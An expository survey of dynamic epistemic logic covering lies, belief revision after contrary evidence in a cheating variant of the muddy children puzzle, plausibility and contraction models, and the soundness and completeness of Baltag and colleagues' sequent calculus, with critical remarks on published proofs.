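*Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) examines how the truth of a statement can change when someone repeats it and the listeners believe it each time. A lie can become true by being announced, but further repetition can make it false again. If a statement is true when first announced, its truth value is settled once it has been true twice or false twice in total, because the listeners never restore a possibility they have discarded.

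Van Ditmarsch's reduction axiom assumes a credulous listener, who ends up believing everything if he already believed the lie was false. In *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) build event models over a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every other statement. They use these models to analyse lies and mistakes, and add events that change facts to represent how agents recover from them.

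## What happens when a deceived agent meets contrary evidence?

A credulous listener ends up believing everything when a lie contradicts his beliefs. The truth can have the same effect on an agent with false beliefs. In their paper on belief revision, Baltag and Sadrzadeh show this with a version of the muddy children puzzle in which two children cheat.

### Two children cheat

Children 1, 2 and 3 are muddy and child 4 is clean. The father makes his announcement q0, and in the first round, q, all four children truthfully say "I don't know". Children 2 and 3 then secretly tell each other that they are muddy. Each can see the other's forehead, so each supplies what the other is missing. With the learning operator, this action is

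π = L_{2,3}((D_2 ∧ D_3)?⊥).

It looks to children 1 and 4 like the action 1, in which nothing happens. In the second round, q′, children 2 and 3 say they know they are muddy, and children 1 and 4 say they do not know. Everyone hears the answers, so q′ looks like itself to every child.

Child 1 sees two muddy foreheads, so the real state looks to her like s_123 ∨ s_23. Her view after the second round is

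(s_123 ∨ s_23)·q0·q·1·q′ = s_123·q0·q·q′ ∨ s_23·q0·q·q′.

The first part is ⊥ because q′ is impossible: if three children are muddy and nobody cheats, child 2 cannot know after one round that she is muddy. The second part is possible because, when only two children are muddy, they do know after one round. Child 1 is clean in s_23, so she concludes that she is clean. Baltag and Sadrzadeh count this as a success of the formalism, since a real child would probably, and reasonably, make the same mistake.

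The calculation relies on child 2's ignorance in s_123·q0·q, which the update inequality cannot establish. Baltag and Sadrzadeh can establish it because their system replaces the inequality with an equality when the situation and the action are both atoms.

Child 4 sees three muddy foreheads and considers s_123 and s_1234 possible. In either state, child 2 sees at least two muddy foreheads and cannot know after one round that she is muddy. Let s″ = s_123·q0·q·π be the real situation after the cheating. Since π looks like 1 to child 4, she has noticed no change, and

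f_4(s″)·q′ = (s_123 ∨ s_1234)·q0·q·q′ = ⊥.

So f_4(s″·q′) = ⊥, which means that child 4 now believes everything, including that she is muddy and that she is clean. Child 1 has an innocent but wrong explanation for the answers, whereas child 4 has no innocent explanation and does not consider cheating possible.

She cannot recover, either. For any later action r, the update inequality gives f_4(s″·q′·r) ≤ ⊥·f_4(r) = ⊥.

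### The same failure in possible-worlds models

The event model for the cheating has two events, *cheat* with precondition D_2 ∧ D_3 and *nothing* with precondition ⊤. Children 2 and 3 link each event only to itself, while children 1 and 4 link both events only to *nothing*. After the product update, the actual world is (s_123, *cheat*), and child 4 links it to (s_123, *nothing*) and (s_1234, *nothing*). The answers in the second round delete both of these worlds, because in those worlds children 2 and 3 do not know that they are muddy. The actual world survives, but child 4 has no links left from it, so □_4 m is true there for every m.

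An honest confession can cause the same collapse. After Anne secretly reads the letter, Bob considers only w and v possible, and Anne knows p in neither. If she truthfully tells him "I know that p", the update deletes w and v and leaves Bob with no possible worlds. Smets gives an equivalent example in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, in which someone peeks at a coin and later confides in a friend. The friend should learn how the coin landed, but ends up believing everything.

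In general, □_A m → [¬m!]□_A m′ is valid for every m′, so if an agent believes m, announcing that m is false makes her believe everything. One response is to exclude such events. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) accepts a plan only if every state it passes through satisfies the axioms of the chosen logic, which for KD45 include consistent beliefs. That is reasonable for someone choosing a plan, but it leaves open what child 4 should believe after the other children have spoken.

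The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar restriction for public announcements, which must have the form "m is true, and every agent considers m possible". According to the encyclopedia, such announcements preserve consistent beliefs in serial and Euclidean models, but this is correct only for a single agent. Suppose that m is true and that Anne and Bob both consider it possible, but Anne wrongly believes that Bob believes ¬m. The announcement is then true, but it contradicts Anne's belief about Bob and leaves her with no possible worlds.

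### Revision instead of update

The classical theory of belief revision concerns which beliefs someone should give up when new information contradicts them. It is known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985. In a simple example from Smets, you believe p and q, and therefore also p ∧ q. If you then learn that p ∧ q is false, you have to give up p or q, but logic does not determine which. AGM therefore states postulates that any reasonable method of revision should satisfy, rather than defining a single method.

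AGM deals with one agent's beliefs about facts. One of its postulates, Success, requires the revised beliefs to include the new information. The postulate fails for announcements that become false once they are heard, such as "p is true and you don't know it". We can save it by taking the revised beliefs to be about the situation before the announcement, but then they do not include what the listener believes about the situation afterwards.

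Baltag and Sadrzadeh add an operator ∗ to the algebra to describe what an agent should believe about the situation after an action. If she holds the theory m, then m∗q is the theory she should hold after the action q. They also apply the operator to pairs of actions, because an agent may have to revise her view of what has been happening. The operator must satisfy five conditions, each with a counterpart in AGM.

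| Condition | Meaning | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| m∗q = m′·q for some m′ | The new theory describes a situation that q could have produced. | Success |
| m·q ≤ m∗q | Revision adds no beliefs that update would not add. | Inclusion |
| If m·q ≠ ⊥, then m∗q ≤ m·q | If q is compatible with the old theory, revision gives every belief that update gives. | Vacuity |
| If m∗q = ⊥, then q = ⊥ | Only an impossible action leads to a contradiction. | Consistency |
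| m∗(q∗q′) = (m∗q)∗q′ | Revising in two steps gives the same result as revising once by the combined action. | Postulates on conjunctions |

Baltag and Sadrzadeh describe the fourth condition as the counterpart of Success, but it requires AGM's Consistency. The first condition is closer to Success. Its m′ is a hypothesis about the situation before q, one that makes sense of q having happened.

The second and third conditions together say that m∗q = m·q whenever m·q ≠ ⊥, so revision differs from update only where update would fail. For an atom s and an atomic action q that can happen in s, the appearance law becomes

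f_A(s·q) = f_A(s)∗f_A(q).

Child 1 still concludes that she is clean, because her theory never conflicts with what she hears. For child 4, f_4(s″·q′) = f_4(s″)∗q′. The action q′ has just taken place, so it is not ⊥. By the fourth condition, f_4(s″)∗q′ is not ⊥ either, so child 4's beliefs remain consistent.

The fifth condition is too strong. Take three different worlds x, y and z, and let T_xz be the test that can happen only in x and z and leaves them unchanged. T_xy, T_yz and T_z are defined in the same way. Someone whose theory is y keeps it after T_yz, because the test is compatible with y, so (y∗T_yz)∗T_xz = y∗T_xz. But T_yz followed by T_xz has the same effect as T_z, so by the fifth condition the result must also equal y∗T_z, which can only be z. The same steps with T_xy in place of T_yz show that y∗T_xz = x, which contradicts the first result.

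The systems in the paper contain all these tests, so no operator can satisfy all five conditions when the propositions are the sets of three or more worlds. AGM avoids the problem by requiring the two results to agree only if the second piece of information is compatible with the beliefs that result from the first. We can drop the fifth condition without losing the result about child 4, whose proof does not use it. Baltag and Sadrzadeh remark that they do not need it as a separate assumption.

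### What the operator leaves open

The remaining conditions do not determine what child 4 believes. One candidate for her new theory is

(s_123 ∨ s_1234)·q0·q·π·q′,

according to which children 2 and 3 have cheated and she still does not know whether she herself is muddy. Another is s_23·q0·q·q′, according to which nobody cheated and only children 2 and 3 are muddy. To hold this second theory, child 4 has to stop believing that child 1 is muddy, although she can see the mud. The first four conditions allow both.

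Baltag and Sadrzadeh say that the honest children learn that they have been deceived. But their theorem shows only that child 4's beliefs are consistent, and child 1, who is also honest, notices nothing.

The second theory is possible because agents can now give up beliefs about facts. In an ordinary epistemic system, an agent who believes a fact keeps believing it whatever happens. Revision has to break this law, or nobody could correct a mistaken belief about a fact. But the conditions do not distinguish beliefs that rest on good evidence from beliefs that are easy to give up.

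All agents share the same operator ∗ and the same update operation. Baltag and Sadrzadeh planned to give each agent its own ∗, and they reported that they were working on a complete sequent calculus for the system.

### Ranking the possibilities

Plausibility models, which Baltag and Smets developed for dynamic epistemic logic, contain the information that the conditions on ∗ leave out. Each agent ranks the worlds she has not ruled out from most to least plausible, and she believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. The ranking also determines her conditional beliefs: she believes m′ given m when m′ is true in all the most plausible worlds where m is true. The model therefore already specifies how she would revise her beliefs if she learned m.

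Events are also ranked by plausibility, and the action-priority rule combines this ranking with the ranking of worlds. Among the pairs an agent cannot tell apart, (w, e) is more plausible than (v, e′) if e is more plausible than e′. The ranking of w and v decides only when the two events are equally plausible. New information thus takes precedence over old beliefs.

In the cheating puzzle, we can let children 1 and 4 consider both *cheat* and *nothing* possible, with *nothing* more plausible. Suppose that all the states they consider possible are equally plausible at first. After the cheating, child 4 considers four worlds possible:

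- (s_123, *nothing*) and (s_1234, *nothing*), which are the most plausible;
- (s_123, *cheat*) and (s_1234, *cheat*), which are less plausible.

The answers in the second round rule out the first two worlds. She now believes that children 2 and 3 have cheated, and she still does not know whether she is muddy. Child 1 believes that she is clean, because (s_23, *nothing*) is the most plausible world left, but she still considers (s_123, *cheat*) possible. If she sees in a mirror that she is muddy, she will conclude that the others cheated.

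True information cannot make an agent's beliefs inconsistent in such a model, because the worlds the agent has not ruled out always include the actual one, and a true announcement never deletes it. An agent has a false belief only when it ranks some other world as more plausible than the actual one. However, the modeller has to list cheating as a possible event and decide how plausible it is for each child.

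An agent may also trust a speaker without treating what she says as certain. Smets gives the example of a professor who feels like a genius and knows that he is a genius, drunk or both. He finds it most plausible that he is a sober genius, less plausible that he is drunk and not a genius, and least plausible that he is a drunk genius, which is the truth. A friend then tells him that he is drunk. If he trusts her strongly, he ranks every world where he is drunk above every world where he is sober, which logicians call a radical upgrade. If he barely trusts her, he moves only the most plausible of the worlds where he is drunk to the top, which is a conservative upgrade. Either way, he now believes that he is drunk and not a genius. If he later learns that he is a genius after all, the radical upgrade leads him to believe that he is a drunk genius, while the conservative one leads him back to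 believing that he is sober.

The logic of these updates has a complete set of reduction axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The static language must be richer than before, with one operator for what an agent has ruled out and another for beliefs that would survive any true information.

### When the new information is only a "might"

Plausibility models cannot represent every change in belief. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe Alice, who believes she locked her office door. If Bob tells her the door is open, the action-priority rule works well. If he says only that it *might* be open, she should stop believing it is closed without starting to believe it is open. They prove that no event model with plausibility rankings has this effect on a model with two worlds, one where the door is closed and a less plausible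 one where it is open.

The two worlds can never end up equally plausible. Alice comes to believe that the door is open if the most plausible event that can happen in the open-door world is strictly more plausible than the most plausible one that can happen in the closed-door world. Otherwise the closed-door world remains more plausible, either because its event is more plausible or because the two events are equally plausible and the old ranking decides.

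Belardinelli and Zhang also object that agents in plausibility models are never wrong about their own beliefs. An employer might sincerely say he believes men and women are equally qualified yet consistently favour one group, and so be mistaken about what he believes.

Their alternative works on ordinary possible-worlds models. After the announcement that m might be false, every agent who believed m adds all the worlds where m is false to those she considers possible, and the other agents' links stay the same. This logic also has complete reduction axioms. But adding every such world can make an agent lose other beliefs too. For example, if the window is broken in some of the worlds where the door is open, Alice stops believing that the window is intact when she hears that the door might be open. Oddly, an agent whose beliefs have already collapsed becomes certain that m is false on hearing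 that it might be. She believed m along with everything else and considered no worlds possible, so the worlds she adds are the only ones she now considers possible.

### Refusing to believe it

An agent can also stay consistent by rejecting any information that contradicts her beliefs. Van Ditmarsch calls such agents sceptical and builds on a proposal by Steiner. Steiner compares them to someone who hears unwelcome news on the telephone, complains about the connection and hangs up.

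For a public announcement of m to a single sceptical agent, the event model has three events. Two occur when the agent considers m possible, one if m is true and the other if m is false. In both cases she believes the announcement is true and accepts it. The third occurs when she already believes ¬m, and it changes nothing. Her beliefs always remain consistent.

With several agents, one may accept the announcement while another rejects it. Two agents need seven events, one for each combination of whether m is true and which agents already believe ¬m, except that the two cases in which both reject the announcement count as one. By the same count, the four children would need 31. An agent who rejects an announcement can still change her beliefs about others. If I believe ¬p but think that you may be undecided, then after hearing "p" I have to allow that you may now believe p.

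Scepticism keeps child 4's beliefs consistent but does not help her understand what happened. She rejects the true statement that children 2 and 3 know they are muddy, and she still believes that nobody has cheated. Van Ditmarsch thinks that never accepting unwelcome information is too weak a response and that believing everything is too strong.

Even a rejected lie can be informative, as he shows with the riddle of the consecutive numbers. Anne has 2, Bob has 3, and this time Anne opens by lying that she knows Bob's number. Bob does not believe her, because he thinks that she has 2 or 4 and she could not know his number in either case. But he can ask why she tried. If she had 4, she would expect him to have 3 or 5 and would know that he could not believe her. If she had 2, she would think that he might have 1, in which case he would believe her and conclude that she had 0. Her attempt therefore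 gives Bob a reason to think that she has 2.

### Postulates for several agents

AGM was designed for one agent, and logicians are still working out how its postulates should apply to several. Thielscher and Son, in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), restate them for a single possible-worlds model without plausibility rankings, the kind that epistemic planning programs use. They use "revision" to mean that one agent comes to believe something about the facts, and they add a requirement that this not make another agent's beliefs inconsistent. They also restate Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision, one of which requires that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the result be the same as if the first had never arrived.

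These postulates constrain only what agents believe about facts, and only loosely. Thielscher and Son's simplest operator adds the new belief if it is compatible with the agent's old ones. Otherwise it starts again from a model in which agents believe only logical truths. So if Anne discovers that she was wrong about the letter, Bob also loses all his substantive beliefs about the facts. The operator still satisfies all the restated AGM postulates, but it fails two of the postulates for repeated revision. Thielscher and Son call it too drastic for practical use.

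They use event models to define two finer operators. To see how these differ, suppose Anne believes that the letter either says "p" and comes from Clara, or says "not p" and comes from Dan.

- **The first operator** removes worlds when the news fits Anne's beliefs, and changes the facts in each world she considers possible when it does not. If she hears p, she concludes that the letter is from Clara. If she then hears that p is false after all, the operator changes only p, so she still thinks that the letter is from Clara. Had she heard only the second message, she would have concluded that it was from Dan. This violates the postulate about contradictory messages.
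- **The second operator** changes the facts in every world she considers possible, whether or not the news fits. The order of the messages no longer matters here. But after hearing p, she considers it possible that the letter says "p" and comes from Dan, and so she fails to draw a conclusion that follows from what she believed and what she heard.

Thielscher and Son state that the second operator satisfies all their postulates, but the example violates their version of Vacuity. The news was compatible with Anne's beliefs, so she should have kept every conclusion that follows from adding it to them. In their closing discussion, they say more cautiously that their operators satisfy most of the postulates but not all.

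Neither operator applies to child 4, because she hears an announcement about what other children know, and the operators revise only beliefs about facts. Thielscher and Son leave announcements, and postulates for beliefs about other agents' beliefs, to future work.

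## How does the sequent calculus work, and what do its soundness and completeness theorems show?

The proofs about muddy children and altered messages were calculations with inequalities, and at each step we had to work out which law to apply. A sequent calculus turns the permitted steps into explicit rules, so a computer can check a proof without interpreting the symbols. The calculus Baltag and colleagues published in 2007 covers epistemic systems with ordinary update, but not the revision operator ∗.

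### How to evaluate a context

An action sequent has an action as its conclusion, and its context is a list of actions and agents. A proposition sequent has a proposition as its conclusion, and its context can also contain propositions. One example is

m, A, q, B ⊢ m′.

The comma does not simply mean "and", because the items are of different kinds and their order matters. We evaluate the context of a proposition sequent from left to right, starting from ⊤. Each item changes the value x reached so far:

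| Next item | New value |
|---|---|
| a proposition m | x ∧ m |
| an action q | x·q |
| an agent A | f_A(x) |

Evaluating the list m, A, q, B from left to right gives the values m, f_A(m), f_A(m)·q and f_B(f_A(m)·q). The sequent m, A, q, B ⊢ m′ is valid in an epistemic system when f_B(f_A(m)·q) ≤ m′.

In an action sequent we start from 1, and an action q′ changes the current value x to x•q′. The context q, A, q′ therefore has the value f_A(q)•q′. *A Proof-Theoretic Semantic Analysis of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Frittella, Greco and colleagues, 2018) calls this way of interpreting mixed contexts "rather clumsy", though it gives every context a definite meaning.

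To read a sequent aloud, we use the adjoints to move the items to the right one at a time. These statements are equivalent:

f_B(f_A(m)·q) ≤ m′

f_A(m)·q ≤ □_B m′

f_A(m) ≤ [q]□_B m′

m ≤ □_A[q]□_B m′

The sequent means "in situation m, Anne believes that after q Bob will believe m′". We can read this directly from the context by taking A as "Anne believes that", q as "after q" and B as "Bob believes that".

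The secret reading of the letter shows why the order matters. In this example, q is the action in which Anne reads "p", and q looks to Bob like 1.

- w, B, q ⊢ p means that Bob believes that p is true after any reading of "p". This is valid, because (w ∨ v)·q = w·q ≤ p.
- w, q, B ⊢ p means that after Anne has read "p", Bob believes p. This fails in the possible-worlds model of the story, where he still considers both w and v possible.

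An agent in a context can also make a false conclusion derivable. Let n be the proposition that Anne does not know whether p is true. Then w, q, B ⊢ n is valid, although w, q ⊢ n is not, because n follows from the situation as it appears to Bob but not from the real situation. Baltag and colleagues call an agent's view of the context an epistemic resource, since the agent's conclusions depend on it.

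A proposition that comes later in the context acts as a condition. For example, m, A, m′ ⊢ m″ is valid when f_A(m) ∧ m′ ≤ m″, so Anne believes that if m′ is true, then m″ is too. The calculus cannot express this belief as a formula, because that would require an implication m′ → m″, and the calculus has neither implication nor negation.

### The rules

In the table below, Γ and Γ′ are any contexts, Δ contains only actions, Σ contains only agents, and p is a fact. The rules for f_A and □_A have the same form in action sequents.

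| Rule | From | Derive |
|---|---|---|
| f_A left | m, A, Γ ⊢ m′ | f_A(m), Γ ⊢ m′ |
| f_A right | Γ ⊢ m | Γ, A ⊢ f_A(m) |
| □_A left | m, Γ ⊢ m′ | □_A m, A, Γ ⊢ m′ |
| □_A right | Γ, A ⊢ m | Γ ⊢ □_A m |
| Update left | m, q, Γ ⊢ m′ | m·q, Γ ⊢ m′ |
| Update right | Γ, Σ ⊢ m and Δ, Σ ⊢ q | Γ, Δ, Σ ⊢ m·q |
| [q] left | m ⊢ m′ and Δ ⊢ q | [q]m, Δ ⊢ m′ |
| [q] right | Γ, q ⊢ m | Γ ⊢ [q]m |
| Fact | Γ ⊢ p | Γ, q ⊢ p |
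| Cut | Γ ⊢ m and m, Γ′ ⊢ m′ | Γ, Γ′ ⊢ m′ |

The right rules for □_A and [q] express the adjoint properties of belief and update. The left rule for □_A holds because f_A(□_A m) ≤ m, which means that if Anne believes m in a situation, m is true in that situation as it appears to her. The left and right rules for each symbol also match, so the calculus needs m ⊢ m as an axiom only when m is a single letter, as a referee pointed out to Baltag and colleagues. For instance, the left rule takes us from m ⊢ m to □_A m, A ⊢ m, and the right rule from there to □_A m ⊢ □_A m.

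In the left rules for f_A, □_A, update and [q], the formula that the rule introduces must come first in the context, because an agent or an action applies to everything before it. If another proposition n came first, the context n, f_A(m) would have the value n ∧ f_A(m), but n, m, A would have the value f_A(n ∧ m).

Cut has the same restriction. Without the restriction, we could take the valid sequents q ⊢ ⊤ and n, ⊤ ⊢ n and replace ⊤ with q in the second to get n, q ⊢ n, which would mean that every proposition remains true after every action.

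The fact rule allows the step from Γ ⊢ p to Γ, q ⊢ p only when p is a fact. In 2004, Baltag and colleagues also had the reverse rule, from Γ, q ⊢ p to Γ ⊢ p. It suited their earlier definition of a fact, but it would give a wrong result in the letter story. At v the letter contains "not p", so Anne cannot read "p" there, and v, q ⊢ p is trivially valid because v·q = ⊥. The reverse rule would then yield v ⊢ p. The 2007 calculus omits this rule.

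### Copying, dropping and reordering

Propositions obey the three ordinary structural rules. We can add a proposition anywhere in a context, merge two neighbouring copies of the same proposition, and swap two neighbouring propositions. We cannot move a proposition past an action or an agent, since "m was true before q" and "m is true after q" are different assumptions. None of the three rules holds for actions, as we saw in the muddy children example.

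They do not hold for agents either, and adding one of them amounts to an assumption about belief.

- If we could always drop an agent, going from Γ, A, Γ′ ⊢ m to Γ, Γ′ ⊢ m, then m ≤ f_A(m) would hold for every m, so all of Anne's beliefs would be true.
- If we could always repeat an agent, going from Γ, A, Γ′ ⊢ m to Γ, A, A, Γ′ ⊢ m, then f_A(f_A(m)) ≤ f_A(m) would hold, so Anne would believe that she believes what she believes.

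The 2007 calculus has one structural rule for agents, which lets us derive 1 ⊢ q from A ⊢ q. This rule expresses the unit inequality, 1 ≤ f_A(1). The 2004 calculus instead let us add an agent at the start of an action sequent. We could then derive A ⊢ 1 from ⊢ 1, which means f_A(1) ≤ 1, so no agent could suspect a hidden action when nothing was happening.

### Deriving a law about future beliefs

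Deriving □_A[f_A(q)]m ⊢ [q]□_A m, the law used to predict Anne's beliefs after q, takes nine steps in the calculus. Let k be [f_A(q)]m, the proposition that m will be true after the action that Anne thinks is happening.

| Step | Sequent | Obtained by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k ⊢ k | identity |
| 2 | □_A k, A ⊢ k | □_A left, from 1 |
| 3 | q, A ⊢ f_A(q) | f_A right, from q ⊢ q |
| 4 | □_A k, q, A ⊢ k·f_A(q) | update right, from 2 and 3 |
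| 5 | k, f_A(q) ⊢ m | [q] left, from m ⊢ m and f_A(q) ⊢ f_A(q) |
| 6 | k·f_A(q) ⊢ m | update left, from 5 |
| 7 | □_A k, q, A ⊢ m | **cut**, from 4 and 6 |
| 8 | □_A k, q ⊢ □_A m | □_A right, from 7 |
| 9 | □_A k ⊢ [q]□_A m | [q] right, from 8 |

Steps 2 and 3 describe Anne's view of the situation and her view of the action, and step 4 combines them. The cut removes k·f_A(q), which does not occur in the conclusion. Baltag and colleagues report that cut cannot be eliminated from their calculus. Dyckhoff, Sadrzadeh and Truffaut later presented a cut-free one in *Algebra, proof theory and applications for an intuitionistic logic*.

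Frittella and colleagues point out that the law is equivalent to the update inequality. We have already derived the law from the inequality. For the converse, take any situation n and let m = f_A(n)·f_A(q). Then f_A(n) ≤ [f_A(q)]m, so n ≤ □_A[f_A(q)]m. The law gives n ≤ [q]□_A m, which means f_A(n·q) ≤ m = f_A(n)·f_A(q).

The converse, [q]□_A m ⊢ □_A[f_A(q)]m, fails for two reasons, one of which is that q may be impossible. When the letter reads "not p", v·q = ⊥, so v ≤ [q]□_B m for every m, including ⊥. But □_B[f_B(q)]⊥ = □_B[1]⊥ = □_B ⊥, which does not hold at v because Bob does not believe a contradiction there. The knowledge axiom of the possible-worlds theory avoids this problem by adding the condition "pre(q) →", which we cannot write in a calculus without implication.

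The converse can also fail where q is possible, because the update inequality may be strict. The axioms allow f_B(w·q) = w, and then w ≤ [q]□_B p. But Bob does not believe p at w, so w is not below □_B[1]p. In a strong system, the converse holds in any situation n that forms a coherent pair with q. If n ≤ [q]□_A m, then f_A(n)·f_A(q) = f_A(n·q) ≤ m, and moving both maps to the right of the inequality gives n ≤ □_A[f_A(q)]m.

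### Adding a scenario

The rules contain no information about letters or muddy children. To reason about a story, we add sequents that describe it as extra axioms, and Baltag and colleagues do this for the altered message. For the secret reading of the letter, let p̄ be the fact that p is false. The axioms are:

- **Appearances of situations:** w, A ⊢ w ∨ v and w, B ⊢ w ∨ v
- **Appearances of actions:** q, A ⊢ q and q, B ⊢ 1
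- **Kernel:** p̄, q ⊢ ⊥
- **Facts:** w ⊢ p and v ⊢ p̄

We can now derive that Anne will believe p.

| Step | Sequent | Obtained by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w, q, A ⊢ (w ∨ v)·q | update right, from the two appearance axioms for Anne |
| 2 | w, q ⊢ p | fact rule, from w ⊢ p |
| 3 | v, q ⊢ ⊥ | cut, from v ⊢ p̄ and p̄, q ⊢ ⊥ |
| 4 | v, q ⊢ p | cut, from 3 and ⊥ ⊢ p |
| 5 | w ∨ v, q ⊢ p | ∨ left, from 2 and 4 |
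| 6 | (w ∨ v)·q ⊢ p | update left, from 5 |
| 7 | w, q, A ⊢ p | cut, from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | w ⊢ [q]□_A p | □_A right, then [q] right |

These are the steps of the algebraic proof. Step 1 replaces the real situation and action with their appearances, and steps 3 and 4 eliminate the alternative that the action rules out. The same pattern works for the altered message, except that we replace the situation and action with their appearances twice, first to Anne and then to Bob.

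For Bob, the update rule gives w, q, B ⊢ (w ∨ v)·1, from which we can derive w, q, B ⊢ w ∨ v. If we add the axioms w ⊢ n and v ⊢ n, we get w ⊢ [q]□_B n, so after the reading Bob believes that Anne does not know whether p is true. We cannot derive w, q ⊢ n by the fact rule, because n is not a fact.

Baltag and colleagues introduce an axiom of the form m, A ⊢ m′ when f_A(m) = m′, but the axiom expresses only f_A(m) ≤ m′. So w, B ⊢ w ∨ v also holds in a system where w looks like ⊥ to Bob and he believes everything. A second axiom, w ∨ v ⊢ f_B(w), expresses the other half of the equation. Similarly, p̄, q ⊢ ⊥ means that q is impossible when p is false. To express that q is impossible only when p is false, we would have to add [q]⊥ ⊢ p̄.

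Even without negation, we can write the claim that Bob remains ignorant. The sequent

w, q, □_B p ⊢ ⊥

means that w, followed by q, is incompatible with Bob's believing p. We cannot derive it, even with the two additional axioms, since they still allow f_B(w·q) = w. The axiom w ∨ v ⊢ f_B(w·q) would rule this out, but it is still not enough. The element w·q could be a join of two situations, one that looks to Bob like w and one that looks to him like v, and in the first of these he believes p. The simplest remedy is to add the sequent itself as an axiom, which assumes Bob's ignorance instead of proving it.

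### Soundness

The soundness theorem states that every derivable sequent is valid in every distributive epistemic system, meaning one whose lattice M satisfies the distributive law for ∧ and ∨. The proof shows that each rule leads from valid sequents to a valid sequent. Baltag and colleagues give the main cases and refer to Sadrzadeh's thesis for the others.

The right rule for update depends on the update inequality. Suppose that Σ consists of the single agent A, that x is the value of Γ, and that y is the composition of the actions in Δ. If both premises are valid, then

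f_A(x) ≤ m and f_A(y) ≤ q.

Update preserves order in both arguments, so f_A(x)·f_A(y) ≤ m·q. The value of the context Γ, Δ, A is f_A(x·y), and by the update inequality

f_A(x·y) ≤ f_A(x)·f_A(y) ≤ m·q.

So the conclusion is valid. If Σ is A, B, we use the inequality twice:

f_B(f_A(x·y)) ≤ f_B(f_A(x)·f_A(y)) ≤ f_B(f_A(x))·f_B(f_A(y)) ≤ m·q.

If Σ is empty, we need only the fact that update preserves order. The agents appear in both premises because the rule combines each agent's view of the situation with the same agent's view of the actions. The actions appear in only one premise, so the rule uses each once.

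The left rule for update is simpler, because the sequence m, q has the same value as m·q, so whatever follows in the context acts on the same element. Baltag and colleagues instead write the value of m, q, Γ as (m·q) ∧ x, where x is the value of Γ alone. This is wrong when Γ contains an agent. For example, the value of m, q, B is f_B(m·q), not (m·q) ∧ f_B(⊤). The mistake does not affect the theorem.

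### Why the lattice must be distributive

The rule that requires distributivity is the left rule for "or" in proposition sequents:

from Γ, m, Γ′ ⊢ n and Γ, m′, Γ′ ⊢ n, derive Γ, m ∨ m′, Γ′ ⊢ n.

The left rule for ∨ on propositions can fail when the lattice is not distributive. In the five-element lattice ⊥, a, b, c, ⊤, the sequents a, b ⊢ ⊥ and a, c ⊢ ⊥ are valid because a ∧ b and a ∧ c are ⊥. The rule then gives a, b ∨ c ⊢ ⊥, which is invalid because b ∨ c = ⊤ and a ∧ ⊤ = a. The corresponding rule for actions is sound even if Q is not a distributive lattice, because its comma means composition, which distributes over joins in every quantale.

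In 2004, Baltag and colleagues stated the theorem for all epistemic systems, although their calculus already contained a version of the rule that fails in the same lattice. They also listed the algebra's coverage of non-distributive lattices as an advantage for applications such as non-classical physics, but the calculus does not cover those lattices.

The restriction matters only when an "or" shares its context with another proposition. In the derivation about Anne, the only other item is the action q, and update by q preserves joins in any lattice. We could therefore make the calculus sound for all epistemic systems by allowing the left rule for "or" only when the rest of the context consists of actions and agents that come after the "or". The algebraic proof of the muddy children puzzle needs only this weaker rule. But we would then need a new completeness proof.

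### Completeness

Conversely, the completeness theorem shows that every sequent valid in all distributive epistemic systems is derivable. Baltag and colleagues prove this by constructing a single system in which every underivable sequent fails.

We can build an algebra from the formulas themselves. We treat two propositions as the same element when each is derivable from the other, and write m ≤ m′ when m ⊢ m′ is derivable. The cut rule makes this relation transitive. We do the same for actions. We then define the operations using the formulas, so updating the element m by the element q gives the element m·q. Logicians call this kind of structure a Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra.

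We have to check that equivalent formulas lead to equivalent updates. Suppose that m ⊢ m′ and q ⊢ q′ are derivable. The right rule for update gives m, q ⊢ m′·q′, and the left rule then gives m·q ⊢ m′·q′. If m′ ⊢ m and q′ ⊢ q are also derivable, the same steps give m′·q′ ⊢ m·q, so the two updates are equivalent.

Each law of epistemic systems needs a derivation. For the update inequality, we start from m, A ⊢ f_A(m) and q, A ⊢ f_A(q). The right rule for update gives m, q, A ⊢ f_A(m)·f_A(q), and two left rules turn this into f_A(m·q) ⊢ f_A(m)·f_A(q). For the adjoint property, suppose m ⊢ □_A m′ is derivable. A cut with □_A m′, A ⊢ m′ gives m, A ⊢ m′, and therefore f_A(m) ⊢ m′.

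An epistemic system must have joins of infinitely many elements, but a formula contains only finitely many symbols. Baltag and colleagues use ideals to obtain the infinite joins. An ideal is a non-empty set of elements that contains everything below any of its members and the join of any two of its members. The ideals, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice. The join of infinitely many ideals consists of every element that lies below the join of finitely many members of those ideals.

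Each element m corresponds to the ideal ↓m of elements below it. The appearance of an ideal I to Anne is the set of elements below f_A(m) for some m in I, and update and composition are defined similarly. These operations preserve infinite joins because each element of such a join lies below a join of finitely many elements of the ideals, and the original operations preserve finite joins. The adjoints also match, because the largest ideal whose appearance to Anne lies inside ↓m is ↓□_A m.

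Since ↓m ⊆ ↓m′ exactly when m ≤ m′, adding the ideals creates no new entailments between formulas. Every context entails its own value, as we can show by building up the context one item at a time. So any sequent Γ ⊢ m that is valid in the system of ideals is derivable, because we can derive m from the value of Γ and then obtain Γ ⊢ m by cut.

### A missing rule

The published proof checks joins of two elements, but finite joins also include the join of no elements, which is ⊥. Update must preserve this join in both arguments, so an impossible action must lead to ⊥ from every situation. As printed, the calculus cannot prove this, because its rule for ⊥ in proposition sequents, ⊥ ⊢ m, applies to the impossible proposition, and no rule covers the impossible action.

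To see that the law is underivable, let 0 be the impossible action, which the calculus also writes as ⊥. Take any derivation of a proposition sequent that uses no scenario axioms. In its proposition sequents, delete all actions and agents from the contexts and replace m·q, [q]m, f_A(m) and □_A m by m. Every rule for proposition sequents then becomes a correct step of ordinary logic. A derivation of ⊤·0 ⊢ ⊥ would therefore become a proof of ⊤ ⊢ ⊥ in ordinary logic, which is impossible. But ⊤·0 = ⊥ holds in every epistemic system, so the sequent is valid and the completeness theorem is false for the rules as printed.

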